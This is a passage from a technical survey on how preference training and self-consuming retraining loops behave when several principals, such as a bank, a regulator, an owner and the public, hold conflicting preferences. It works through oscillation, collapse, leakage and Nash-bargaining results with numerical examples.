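The model spirals away from the even mixture if this number is above 1, which is Chen and colleagues' condition for oscillation. The number has the same form as the multiplier for the anchored adapters, where each step also combined a pull toward the centre with a sideways push.

If α = 1, the developer always uses the latest model as the anchor. The multiplier is then above 1 for any positive a, β and λ, so taking smaller steps cannot make this model settle. If λ = 0, the current model does not influence the data, so the sideways push disappears and any α below 1 brings the model back.

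### What happens with the three principals

For the three principals, a = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. With α = 0.5, the multiplier is 1/4 + (βλ)²/108, which exceeds 1 when βλ is above 9.

Suppose βλ is 12 and the model starts with 40% plain answers, 30% warnings and 30% refusals. Applying the exact update repeatedly gives the following rounded percentages once the swings reach full size.

| Updates so far | Plain | Warning | Refusal |
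|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 6 | 55 |
| 13 | 12 | 16 | 72 |
| 14 | 5 | 60 | 35 |
| 15 | 19 | 71 | 10 |
| 16 | 64 | 31 | 5 |
| 17 | 70 | 9 | 22 |

After 18 updates, refusals lead again, at 68%. Each leading answer is replaced by one that two of the three principals prefer. If a round took a month, the chatbot would mostly refuse for two months, then mostly add warnings for two, then mostly give plain answers for two, although no principal had changed its ranking.

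Chen and colleagues also prove that the model converges to a single outcome from every starting point if

α + (βλ/2)‖Ã‖ < 1

Ã is the table of vote shares minus one half, and ‖Ã‖ is the largest factor by which multiplying by Ã can scale a vector's length. Under this condition, applying the update to any two models brings them closer together. For the three principals, ‖Ã‖ is √3/6, or about 0.29, so with α = 0.5 the guarantee holds when βλ is below about 3.46.

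When βλ is between 3.46 and 9, a model that starts close enough to the even mixture converges to it. At βλ = 8, its distance from the even mixture shrinks by about 8% per round. The theorem does not cover models that start further away. In a direct calculation at βλ = 8, a model that started with 98% plain answers also spiralled inward, and after eight updates no answer had more than 44%. One run cannot rule out a lasting cycle from some other start. A third-order expansion of the update shows that the swings are small when βλ is just above 9 and grow as βλ increases, so a developer who raised the settings gradually would see some warning.

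A developer who doesn't know the principals' preferences needs a more cautious rule. For K possible answers, Chen and colleagues' general condition is α + βλ(K − 1)/4 < 1. With α = 0.5, βλ must be below 1 for three answers and below about 0.002 for a thousand. If each answer has a clear majority for or against it in at most d comparisons, d can replace K − 1. Without such a restriction, the guarantee is of little practical use for a language model, because the number of possible answers is enormous.

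### Is the even mixture a good outcome?

When the group's ranking is circular, any single answer loses to another by two votes to one. A model that gives each of the three answers a third of the time cannot be beaten, because every answer wins half the votes against it on average. This even mixture is therefore the Nash equilibrium when two models compete for the principals' votes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that alignment methods should return a probability distribution over answers, partly because no answer in a circular ranking beats all the others.

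The mixture treats the three principals equally, but it may satisfy none of them. A customer who asked the same question twice could get advice the first time and a refusal the second. A regulator that requires a warning on every piece of risky advice would not accept a chatbot that omits the warning from half of its advice.

Some newer methods aim for this equilibrium directly. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) split the preference between two answers into a difference in scores and a cyclic part, much as games can be split into potential and harmonic parts. They train on the score part first and add the cyclic part later. Including the cyclic part improved their reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark only modestly, by 1.23% for one small model. They tested the resulting language models for answer quality, which is not direct evidence that this schedule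 prevents rotation.

### How consistent majorities lead to collapse

Now suppose the bank adopts the developer's ranking and the regulator ranks the answers in the reverse order. Every vote is still two to one, but the majorities are no longer circular. Plain answers beat warnings, and both beat refusals. These preferences are *strongly transitive*, which means that for any three answers taken in order, the majority for the first over the third is at least as large as the majorities for the first over the second and the second over the third.

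Chen and colleagues prove that if α = 1, preferences are strongly transitive, and a mild condition rules out exact ties, the model's probability of giving the top answer approaches 100%. If α is below 1, the other answers keep some probability, but it can become tiny. The table compares the two sets of preferences for α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5.

| βλ | Circular majorities | Consistent majorities |
|---|---|---|
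| 3 | settles at a third of each answer | settles at 78% plain answers |
| 12 | rotates | settles at 99.9% plain answers |

The collapse happens because the vote margins behave roughly like differences in a single score. If they were exactly that, one answer's advantage over another would be the same whatever the data contained, and every round would push the model in the same direction. With α = 1, these pushes accumulate without limit. The outcome is stable, but the regulator has no lasting influence on it despite holding a third of the votes.

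Whether a moving anchor is useful or harmful therefore depends on what the reward represents. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs an example with one fixed reward, in which a model with a fixed reference stops improving while one that resets its reference every 100 steps continues to improve. If the reward measures whether code runs correctly, a developer would want the continued improvement. If it represents a two-to-one vote between organisations, the same resets remove the minority's preferred behaviour.

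### Influence through the choice of comparisons

Many preferences are neither circular nor strongly transitive. Suppose the bank again adopts the developer's ranking, but the regulator keeps its original one. Plain answers beat warnings and refusals by two votes to one each, which makes them the *Condorcet winner*. Warnings beat refusals unanimously.

IPO can still favour warnings, because it rewards a response for how often it beats the responses in the data. If half of those responses are refusals and the rest are split equally between warnings and plain answers, warnings win 71% of the time and plain answers 63%. Warnings have the higher win rate whenever refusals make up more than a third of the data. The regulator could therefore get more warnings by adding refusals to the data, even if every principal votes honestly.

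Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed mix of data avoids this problem for all preferences, although whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some mix puts it first. Bradley–Terry rewards can similarly rank another option above the Condorcet winner. In an example by Xing, A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by a much larger margin. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the fitted scores rank B above A.

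Data from the current model can help here, because refusals appear less often in the data as the model gives fewer of them, and plain answers then rank first again. A high λ therefore corrects the ranking in this case, although it destabilizes the model when the majorities are circular.

### The HelpSteer simulations

Chen and colleagues tested their results on NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, in which people scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four answers to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of answers, they picked one of the five attributes at random and used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference in scores on that attribute into a vote share.

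This produced 4,924 strongly transitive cases and 118 circular ones. Chen and colleagues left out the other 2,455. They then applied the IPO update 3,000 times to each list of four probabilities, starting from equal probabilities. They simulated the formula with preferences derived from real ratings and did not train a language model.

In the circular cases, the average size of the swings increased with both α and βλ. The swings also varied widely between cases at the same settings. The theory allows this because its condition for oscillation was derived for a perfectly symmetrical circle of three answers. In the strongly transitive cases, high settings made the model almost always give the same answer. But when Chen and colleagues varied β and λ separately, a higher λ left the answers slightly more varied on average. The main causes of collapse in these cases were aggressive updates and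 a moving anchor, not the use of the model's own answers.

The same patterns appeared when they estimated each vote share from only five simulated votes, although the timing and size of the swings could vary greatly between runs based on the same preferences. The patterns also appeared with Direct Preference Optimization, a widely used method that assumes the Bradley–Terry model. With that method, α had little effect on the size of the swings.

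The circles in Chen and colleagues' data came from switching between attributes at random. If they had used the same attribute for all six pairs of answers to a prompt, the scores would have ranked the answers, and no circle could have appeared. The number 118 therefore does not measure how common circles are in human feedback.

### How common are circular preferences?

If three principals each ranked three answers at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 1 in 18, would form a circle. Real preferences are not random, and how often they form circles depends heavily on who votes and on what. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner, compared with 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service. Some of the polls without one may have had ties rather than circles.

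The most direct evidence from AI feedback is Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Xing used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models and split the log odds of winning into a part that can be explained by giving each model a single score and a cyclic part. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. Noise would produce a gap this large about 0.8% of the time, so the cyclic part is probably real, but it is small.

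Votes can also have a cyclic part without a circle of majorities. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, no Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly, but the order is still clearly A, B, C. The votes compare whole models, pooling results across many prompts and voters. Xing notes that this pooling can itself create a cyclic pattern. It could also hide circles that occur on particular prompts, such as those where a bank and a regulator disagree.

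Circles are easier to find when voters judge by different criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats six measures of model performance, including accuracy, running time and output length, as voters that rank language models. Its search found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard exam benchmark. This setup resembles organisations with separate goals more closely than Chatbot Arena does. But the search checked every group of three measures for any three models that formed a circle, so it shows that circles exist in most subjects, not that a typical trio of principals would produce one.

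Developers also use AI models as judges, and a single judge's preferences can be circular. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that in repeated comparisons one model can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It explains this by supposing that the model draws on several competing rankings, each of them consistent, which can produce a circle when the model's choices are pooled. One AI judge may thus behave like the three principals combined, so replacing human voters with it would not necessarily remove the problem.

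Whether a circular ranking affects training also depends on how finely the reward model distinguishes answers. Suppose it can only distinguish answers that contain a warning from those that don't. It then has to give plain answers and refusals the same score, and with equal numbers of each, the votes for and against warnings cancel. This removes the circle, along with all the information in the votes. Dong and colleagues found this trade-off in data on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. More detailed representations lost less information but exposed more disagreement that no single score could fit.

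Published training runs are usually too short to show a rotation. In the three-principal example, a full rotation takes about six rounds, but *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) trained real language models for only three. One method's win rate on a benchmark fell from 52.37% to 50.83% in the last round, but circular preferences are only one possible cause. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that when each model becomes the next reference, errors from noisy votes carry over and can make performance oscillate.

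## An owner and a public who filter each generation of outputs

Principals can also shape a model without voting or training, by choosing which of its outputs the next version learns from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. The user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. A developer who trains on such data can then filter it again. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, ask which outputs survive if an owner and a public keep filtering in this way with fixed preferences.

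### The loop

The owner is the model's developer, and the public is all its users, treated as one principal. Each has a reward function, r_O or r_P, that scores every possible output. A round has four steps:

1. The owner draws a pool of outputs and selects from it, favouring those with a high r_O.
2. The owner trains the next model on its selections.
3. The public draws a pool of outputs from the new model and selects from it, for example by liking or sharing, favouring those with a high r_P.
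4. The public's selections join the dataset, which also keeps everything from earlier rounds.

The owner and the public both choose outputs by the Bradley–Terry model, extended to more than two options. An output's chance of being picked is its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over the whole pool. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when the pool is very large, this selection multiplies each output's share by e^r and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

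Falahati and colleagues assume that each new model reproduces the owner's selections exactly, and that the original data eventually becomes a negligible share of the dataset. They then give three results that depend on each side's favourites, the outputs it rewards most.

If the owner and the public have the same favourite outputs, all other outputs disappear exponentially fast and the favourites keep their original proportions. A single shared favourite therefore becomes the model's only output. If they share only some favourites, only those survive. If they share none, the model keeps only those of the owner's favourites that the public likes best.

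In all three cases, the outputs that remain are the owner's favourites, narrowed to those the public likes best. An owner with a single favourite therefore leaves the public no influence, even if the owner likes a second choice almost as much and the public would much prefer it. Falahati and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the owner's first-mover advantage. Falahati's (2026) master's thesis, *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, likewise concludes that the order of the filters is critical.

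### Where the owner's advantage comes from

The owner gets its advantage in step 2, because it trains the model before the public selects anything. In the paper's equations, the new model equals the owner's selections, and the owner draws its next pool from that same model. The public's selections can reach the next pool only through the dataset. But the paper also assumes that the dataset looks approximately like the model's own output, even though the public's filter is the difference between the two.

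Taken literally, then, the equations imply that r_P does not affect any later model. All the owner's favourites would remain in their original proportions, including those that the public dislikes. This contradicts the results for overlapping and disjoint favourites, in which the public narrows the outcome. The proofs, which are in an extended version of the paper, would have to include some link from the public's selections to the next model that the published equations omit.

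The simplest such link is for the owner to draw its next pool from what the public has just selected. With large pools, a full round then multiplies each output's share by e^(r_O) and by e^(r_P). After t rounds, the share of output x is proportional to

(original share of x) × e^(t(r_O(x) + r_P(x)))

The order of the filters does not affect this result, because multiplication gives the same answer in either order. The sum r_O + r_P acts as a potential for the model's movement, much as the summed loss did for organisations that took turns training the same weights. The average of this sum over the model's outputs rises in every full round until all the remaining outputs have the same sum. A single filter within a round can lower the average, because each principal selects only for its own reward.

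The formula is also the solution to ordinary preference training with reward r_O + r_P and an anchor of strength 1/t. The model collapses because this anchor weakens with every round. Keeping old data, as in step 4, slows the collapse but favours the same outputs.

Suppose a chatbot starts with equal shares of short, medium and long answers. The owner prefers short answers, the public prefers long ones, and both find medium answers nearly as good. The last two columns give the chatbot's output after ten rounds.

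| Answer | Owner's reward | Public's reward | Share if only the owner's selections count | Share if both filters count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 88% | 0.25% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12% | 99.5% |
| Long | 0 | 1 | 0.004% | 0.25% |

The owner and the public have different favourite answers, so the paper's theorem predicts that only short answers survive. When both filters count equally, the compromise survives instead.

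The theorem's prediction holds if the owner's filter is strong enough. If we multiply the owner's rewards by k, short answers have the highest sum when k > 0.8k + 0.8, that is, when k > 4. With large pools, the owner can therefore set the limits by filtering harder than the public, but not just by filtering first.

### A test with two circles

Falahati and colleagues simulated the loop with points on a plane instead of text. Each principal gave a reward of 1 to any point within a distance of 1 from its chosen centre. Outside that circle, the reward was −2 times the distance to the edge. The initial dataset had 1,000 points spread evenly over a square from −5 to 5 in each direction. In each of 100 rounds, the owner selected 100 points and fitted a *Gaussian mixture*, a simple model made of bell-shaped clusters. The model generated 200 new points, and the public selected 50 of them to add to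 the data.

In the disjoint case, the owner's centre is at 0 on the horizontal axis and the public's is at 3, so the facing edges of the circles are at 1 and 2. At 1, the owner's reward is 1 and the public's is −2, for a sum of −1. At 2, the rewards are reversed and the sum is again −1. Between the circles, on the line joining the centres, the sum is −2. The two facing edges therefore tie for the highest sum, and from an even start the model should end up divided equally between them.

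| Assumption | Centres 1.5 apart (overlapping) | Centres 3 apart (disjoint) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner's selections count | the owner's whole circle | the owner's whole circle |
| Both filters count equally | the overlap | both facing edges |
| Both count, but the owner's is stronger | the overlap | the owner's facing edge |
| The paper's theorems | the overlap | the owner's facing edge |

The simulation matched the last two rows. When the circles overlapped, the points gathered in the overlap, so the public's selections must have influenced the model. When the circles didn't overlap, the points moved into the owner's circle and then toward the part of it that the public preferred.

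This result doesn't show that going first gave the owner control, because the owner's filter was probably also stronger. The owner kept 100 points from a dataset of at least 1,000, while the public kept 50 out of 200. If each point could be selected only once, the public's filter could multiply a point's share by at most 4, while the maximum for the owner's filter was at least 10. In this example, any extra strength in the owner's filter breaks the tie in the owner's favour.

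The result also depends on when the model is measured. A model trained on the owner's selections has been through the owner's filter one more time than the public's. The owner's reward is 3 higher at its own edge than at the public's, so filtering once turns an even split into 95% to 5% in the owner's favour. If the simulation divided rewards by its selection temperature of 0.5, the split would be 99.8% to 0.2%. The public's next filter would restore the even split only in the data, and the next model would favour the owner again.

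The circles are also an easy case for the theorem, because no point between them appeals to both sides. The owner needs only a slightly stronger filter to produce the predicted result, whereas the owner in the answer-length example needed one more than four times as strong. A test that allowed a good compromise would have been more informative.

### A test with GPT-2

The second experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, with preferences about the number of words in a response. Falahati and colleagues started from 10,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The owner selected 1,000 sentences and fine-tuned the model on them for two passes. The model then generated 2,000 responses, and the public selected 1,000 of those.

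When both sides wanted exactly four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds. The other two cases are harder to interpret because the paper's description of the experiment and the caption to its results give different preferred ranges.

| Case | Ranges in the description | Ranges in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | owner 2–4 words, public 4–6 | owner 1–3 words, public 3–5 |
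| Disjoint | owner 1–3 words, public 5–6 | owner 3–4 words, public 5–6 |

In the overlapping case, the average settled at around three to four words, close to the shared length under either set of ranges. In the disjoint case, it first moved to three or four words and then settled at around four. If the owner wanted 3–4 words, four is the owner's favourite length closest to the public's range, as the theorem predicts. If the owner wanted 1–3 words, four is outside both ranges and halfway between them, a compromise that would be evidence against the theorem.

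The caption is more likely to be right, because the paper's discussion of the results also gives the owner's range as 3–4 words. But even if the caption is right, the owner kept a tenth of the initial sentences while the public kept half of the responses, so the owner's stronger filter could again explain the outcome.

### When going first does help

The order of the filters stops mattering only when pools are large, but real users often choose from small ones, such as Midjourney's four pictures. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove that for outputs with near-maximal reward, the error from treating a pool of K outputs as infinitely large is at most a constant times √(log K / K). This bound shrinks slowly as K grows, so it guarantees little for a pool of four.

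A calculation with pools of two shows how much the order of filtering can matter. Outputs X and Y each start with half the total. The owner picks X over Y 90% of the time, and the public picks Y over X 90% of the time. With large pools, the public would exactly reverse the owner's filter, so X and Y would each end every round at 50%.

With pools of two, a principal has a choice only when the pair contains one X and one Y. Half the pairs are mixed at the start, and the owner, who goes first, raises X to 70%. Only 42% of the next pairs are mixed, so the public has fewer chances to choose Y, and X falls only to 53%. The owner's advantage grows each round, and after ten rounds X makes up more than 99% of the output. If the public goes first, Y reaches that share instead.

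This is a first-mover advantage between principals of equal strength, but the owner wins by going first only if X starts above about 40%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar dependence on the starting point when users' preferences gradually adapt to what the model shows them. If the model trains only on outputs that users have selected, it settles on a single output, and which one depends on early advantages.

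### Whether honesty pays

Falahati and colleagues also state that honest reporting is weakly dominant, meaning that neither principal can gain by misreporting its rewards, whatever the other reports. This follows from their rule for which outputs survive, under which the owner always gets one of its favourites and the public always gets the best of what the owner leaves.

If both filters count equally, the theorem fails. In the answer-length example, an owner who multiplies its rewards by five changes the sums to 5 for short answers, 4.8 for medium and 1 for long. The owner then gets short answers instead of medium ones, without lying about its ranking. Filtering the same outputs five times, or selecting more strictly, has the same effect.

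A much smaller exaggeration works if the owner also reports a reward of 0 for medium answers. Suppose each principal can either report honestly or report a reward of 1.1 for its favourite and 0 for the other two. The payoffs below are the true average rewards once the model has settled.

| Owner's report | Public's report | Surviving answers | Owner's payoff | Public's payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
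| honest | honest | medium | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| exaggerated | honest | short | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| honest | exaggerated | long | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| exaggerated | exaggerated | half short, half long | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

This reporting game has an exact potential, which is highest when both principals exaggerate. Each gains by exaggerating, regardless of what the other does, but when both do it they lose the answer that both considered nearly ideal. When data providers exaggerate in opposite directions and a developer averages their reports, the output can still fall between their positions. A filter can't create a compromise this way, because it only keeps or discards what the model already produces.

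If both principals can report their true rewards multiplied by any amount, one of them can always gain by raising its multiplier far enough above the other's, so the game has no equilibrium and the principals may never stop exaggerating. Small pools themselves limit the effect of exaggeration, because even the strictest selector can only pick its favourite from each pool.

### Coverage, equal influence and the starting point

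The paper's best-known result is an impossibility theorem. Falahati and colleagues state that if the owner and the public have different sets of favourites, no loop of this kind can have all three of the following properties:

- *Full coverage*: some outputs that only the owner counts as favourites survive, and so do some that only the public does.
- *Symmetric influence*: exchanging the two reward functions leaves the final outcome unchanged.
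- *Independence from the starting point*: any two initial models that can both produce every output lead to the same outcome.

This theorem holds whether or not the owner has the disputed advantage. If only the owner's selections count, the outputs that only the public favours disappear, so coverage fails. If both filters count equally and pools are large, influence is symmetric, but only the outputs with the highest summed reward survive. Full coverage then requires one of the owner's favourites to tie with one of the public's, and tied outputs keep their original proportions. In the disjoint circles, doubling the initial density of points around the owner's edge would change the final split from half and half to two thirds at the owner's edge and one third at the public's.

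By a related theorem, no asymmetric sequential process can guarantee an outcome that is unique, unaffected by who goes first, and *Pareto optimal* (no alternative would help one principal without hurting the other). With equal filters and large pools, these three conditions conflict only when sums tie. In the answer-length example, medium answers satisfy all three.

The impossibility theorem also assumes that the original data becomes negligible. Suppose half of each new model's training data comes from a fixed reference set with equal numbers of short, medium and long answers, and the other half consists of outputs that passed both filters. With large pools and the rewards above, the model settles at 48% medium answers and 26% each of short and long, whatever mix it produced at the start. This happens because each round multiplies the list of shares by the same matrix of positive numbers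 and rescales the result, and repeating this always leads to the same proportions. Coverage, symmetric influence and independence from the initial model then all hold.

Ferbach and colleagues saw the stabilising effect of reference data in an image generator with a single filter. They generated 50,000 images in each round and kept 2,500, favouring those a classifier could identify with confidence. This rule didn't explicitly favour any type of image, but the proportions of the ten types became increasingly unequal. When two thirds of the training data were real images, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

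However, whoever chooses the reference data can influence the outcome. If the reference set in the answer-length example contained mostly short answers, the model would produce more of them, even if neither filter changed. Wei and colleagues prove that enough reference data leads to a single outcome even when users' preferences shift. They also propose an algorithm that sets the content of the reference data and its share of the training set to steer the model toward a desired result at the lowest cost.

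## Retraining that follows one principal's preference at a time

When an owner and a public both filter every generation of outputs, an output survives only if their combined preferences favour it. A developer could instead have each selection follow one principal's preference. For example, a chatbot's users may belong to two groups with different tastes, and each user picks one of several answers.

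Ferbach and colleagues proved in 2024 that a retraining loop with one fixed reward function ends with only the highest-scoring outputs. The usual remedy was to keep adding real data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati and colleagues show that switching at random between two reward functions can preserve both principals' favourite outputs without any real data. Their proof assumes that no output is a good compromise, and the result depends heavily on this assumption.

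### How a round changes the model

The two principals, A and B, have reward functions r_A and r_B. For each selection, the developer draws K outputs from the current model. It uses r_A with probability q and r_B otherwise, and picks one output by the same Bradley–Terry rule that the owner and the public used. After many selections, it trains the next model to reproduce them exactly. The probability q can represent A's share of the users or the influence the developer has decided to give A.

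Write p(x) for output x's share of the current model's output. With very large pools, selecting by A's reward again multiplies each share by e^(r_A(x)) and rescales. The rescaling divides by Z_A, the average of e^(r_A) over the model's outputs, so x makes up p(x)e^(r_A(x))/Z_A of A's selections. The same holds for B. Since A accounts for a fraction q of all selections, x's share in the next model is

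p(x) × [q e^(r_A(x))/Z_A + (1 − q) e^(r_B(x))/Z_B]

The term in square brackets is x's *multiplier*. An output becomes more common when its multiplier is above 1 and rarer when it is below 1.

Dividing separately by Z_A and Z_B reserves a fixed part of the training data for each principal. A still chooses a fraction q of the examples, however strong B's preferences are. When both principals filter every output, neither has a reserved share.

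### Why 60% of the selections can produce 70% of the output

Suppose A prefers short answers and B prefers long ones. For each principal, e^r is 3 for answers of the length it prefers and 1 for the others. A's preference is used for 60% of the selections, and the model starts with equal numbers of short and long answers.

| Round | Short answers in the model | Short answers among A's selections | Short answers among B's selections |
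|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 55% | 79% | 29% |
| 5 | 65% | 85% | 38% |
| 10 | 69% | 87% | 42% |
| limit | 70% | 87.5% | 43.75% |

The model settles at 70% short answers, although A makes only 60% of the selections. B favours long answers three to one, but short answers are so common in the pools that B still selects them nearly half the time. Falahati and colleagues call it *leakage* when one principal's reward reinforces the other's favourites. A's reward also reinforces long answers, but less, because they are rarer.

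They measure A's leakage by a factor κ_A, which limits how large e^(r_A) can be on B's favourites compared with A's own. In the example, κ_A and κ_B are both 1/3. They prove that if both kinds of favourites survive, all other outputs disappear and the shares converge, then the final share of A's favourites is between

(q − κ_A)/(1 − κ_A) and q/(1 − κ_B)

In the example, this gives a range of 40% to 90%. If each favourite is worth 9 instead of 3, the leakage factors fall to 1/9, the range narrows to between 55% and 67.5%, and the actual share is 62.5%. As the leakage factors approach zero, both limits approach q.

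With only two kinds of output, setting the multipliers to 1 gives the exact share:

q/(1 − κ_B) − (1 − q)κ_A/(1 − κ_A)

The share equals the upper limit when A's reward does not leak at all and the lower limit when B's does not, because a principal benefits when the other's reward leaks and loses when its own does. The wide range in the example therefore shows how much the share depends on both leakage factors.

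### The logarithmic potential

Each round raises the function

Φ = q log Z_A + (1 − q) log Z_B

unless the model has stopped changing. To see why, note that Z_A grows in each round by a factor equal to the average multiplier among A's selections. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so log Z_A rises by at least the average log multiplier among A's selections. The same is true for B. Weighting the two by q and 1 − q shows that Φ rises by at least the average log multiplier among all the selections. Those selections are the next model's outputs, and the multiplier is the ratio of an output's new share to its old one. This average is therefore the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, which is positive whenever they differ.

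In the example, Φ rises from 0.693 at the start to 0.702 after one round and 0.713 in the limit. B's own term falls along the way, because Z_B drops from 2 to 1.6.

Thomas Cover published the same update in 1984 as a method for choosing investments, in *An Algorithm for Maximizing Expected Log Investment Return*. Suppose an investor divides money between two stocks every morning. On 60% of days the first stock triples and the second stays the same, and on the rest the reverse happens. Cover's algorithm repeatedly replaces each stock's share of the investor's wealth with its average share at the end of a day. This leads to a 70–30 split, which gives the fastest long-run growth. The investor holds both stocks because putting everything into one would mean no growth on 40% of days with the first stock, or 60% with the second. The retraining loop keeps both kinds of answer for the same mathematical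 reason.

Because of this connection, existing convergence results apply to any finite list of outputs that all appear in the initial model. *The Generalized Multiplicative Gradient Method for A Class of Convex Optimization Problems* (2022) credits Cover with proving that the objective rises to its maximum, and Csiszár and Tusnády with proving that the shares settle at a single limit. Chu and Li (2026), in *Multiplicative Gradient Method for Log-Homogeneous Optimization*, report that the gap to the maximum after T rounds is at most roughly proportional to 1/T. They also note that Shepp and Vardi found the same update independently of portfolio theory, as a case of expectation maximisation, a standard statistical method.

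Φ is a potential for the model's movement rather than for a game, because A and B have fixed rewards and make no strategic choices. If they could choose what rewards to report, they could gain by exaggerating. If B alone reported that its favourite was worth 9 instead of 3, the share of short answers would fall from 70% to 47.5%. If A then did the same, the share would rise to 62.5%. The more both exaggerate, the closer the split comes to 60–40, so the reserved shares limit what either can gain when there are only two kinds of output.

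### When a compromise takes over

Now add medium-length answers, for which e^r is 2.5 for both principals. Suppose the model gives only medium answers, so that Z_A and Z_B are both 2.5. The multiplier for a few short answers would be

0.6 × 3/2.5 + 0.4 × 1/2.5 = 0.88

The multiplier for long answers would be 0.72. Both kinds would become less common if they appeared. Lee (2026) applies the general test for a maximum to the same kind of function, in a model of document topics, in *Variance Reduction Methods for Dirichlet Expectations*. The test requires a multiplier of exactly 1 for every surviving item and at most 1 for every other item. The all-medium model passes, so the loop ends with only medium answers from any start that includes them.

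A model with equal numbers of short and long answers gives each principal an average e^r of 2. Switching to medium answers as a compromise therefore benefits both principals if those answers have an e^r above 2 for each of them.

| Value of medium answers to both (e^r) | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| 2.1 | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| 2.2 or more | 0% | 100% | 0% |

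The model's behaviour changes abruptly at 2. Just above 2, it gives about 40% short answers and 60% medium ones, and long answers disappear. The average e^r hardly changes for either principal, so a developer who tracked only those averages would miss this large change.

Falahati and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every output outside the two groups of favourites always has a multiplier below 1. They acknowledge that outputs that violate this form an additional compromise group, which the analysis has to include. Their theorem therefore guarantees diversity only where no compromise is attractive enough to take over.

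### How much diversity survives

Even without a compromise, a principal with too little influence loses its favourite completely. Suppose each principal's favourite is worth R times as much to it as the other's favourite. When nearly all answers are short, the multiplier for long answers is q/R + (1 − q)R. This is above 1 only if B makes more than 1/(1 + R) of the selections, a threshold of 25% when R is 3 and 10% when R is 9.

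The number of principals also limits how many kinds of output survive. Φ depends on the model only through Z_A and Z_B, and unless there are ties, at most two kinds of output are needed to maximise it. By the same reasoning, the limit with M principals is M kinds. Outputs that receive identical rewards from every principal count as one kind and keep their original proportions. With two principals, a model can start with thousands of styles and end with two.

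Small pools make it harder for long answers to survive. With pools of two, there is a choice only when one answer is short and the other long. A's reward selects the short answer in 75% of these mixed pairs and B's in 25%, so short answers win 55% of them overall. Short answers therefore gain in every round and eventually take over. They also take over with pools of three. With pools of four, long answers survive, but only at about 10%. The result for pools of two is important because developers often collect preferences by showing people two answers at a time.

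### The link to Nash bargaining

John Nash's bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. A *weighted* version raises one party's gain to the power q and the other's to the power 1 − q, so a larger q favours the first party.

Falahati and colleagues consider models that give A's favourites with probability s and B's favourites the rest of the time. Each principal's payoff is its average reward, and its fallback is a model that gives only the other's favourites. A's gain over its fallback is therefore proportional to s, and B's to 1 − s. If A's gain is raised to the power q and B's to the power 1 − q, their product is proportional to s^q (1 − s)^(1−q), which is highest when s = q, whatever the size of the rewards.

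The paper proves that the loop approaches this bargaining solution if each principal's reward is constant within each group of favourites, all other outputs disappear, and leakage vanishes. In the example with 60% of selections for A, the bargaining solution is 60% short answers, but leakage takes the model to 70%.

The comparison also covers only mixtures of the two groups of favourites, and an outcome outside those mixtures can be better for both principals. Suppose all the rewards in the example with medium answers are four times as large. Then e^r is 81 for a favourite, about 39 for a medium answer and 1 for the least preferred kind. Medium answers disappear because 39 is less than the average of 81 and 1, and leakage is only 1/81. The model settles at about 60% short and 40% long answers, almost exactly the paper's bargaining solution. A gets about 60% of its highest possible reward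 and B about 40%, whereas medium answers would have given each of them 83%.

The potential Φ gives a more general link to the Nash product, one that holds for any amount of leakage and takes all the available outputs into account. Since e^Φ equals Z_A^q × Z_B^(1−q), maximising Φ means maximising a weighted Nash product in which each principal's payoff is its average e^r and its fallback is zero. But using e^r as the payoff treats the principals as risk-seeking. In the last example, a 60% chance of a payoff of 81 is worth more than the certain payoff of 39 from the medium answer, although that answer's reward r is 83% of the maximum. Whether the result is a fair bargain depends on whether e^r describes what the principals want.

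### Tests on points, images and text

In their simplest experiment, Falahati and colleagues placed two reward peaks on a plane, at (2, 2) and (8, 8), with rewards that fell with squared distance from each peak. They drew pools of 100 points, made 500 selections per round and retrained a Gaussian mixture for 50 rounds. The model kept a cluster near each peak when they used the two rewards equally, but only one narrow cluster when they used a single reward. The model had one cluster for the first ten rounds and two after that, so the experiment could not have revealed a third group.

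When they moved the peaks closer together, the two clusters merged at a distance of about 2. With a selection temperature of 1 and equal use of both rewards, the potential Φ also predicts a merger, but at a distance of about 1.4. When the peaks are closer than that, Φ favours a single point halfway between them. When they are farther apart, it favours two points, which are 0.8 apart for peaks 1.5 apart and 1.9 apart for peaks 2 apart.

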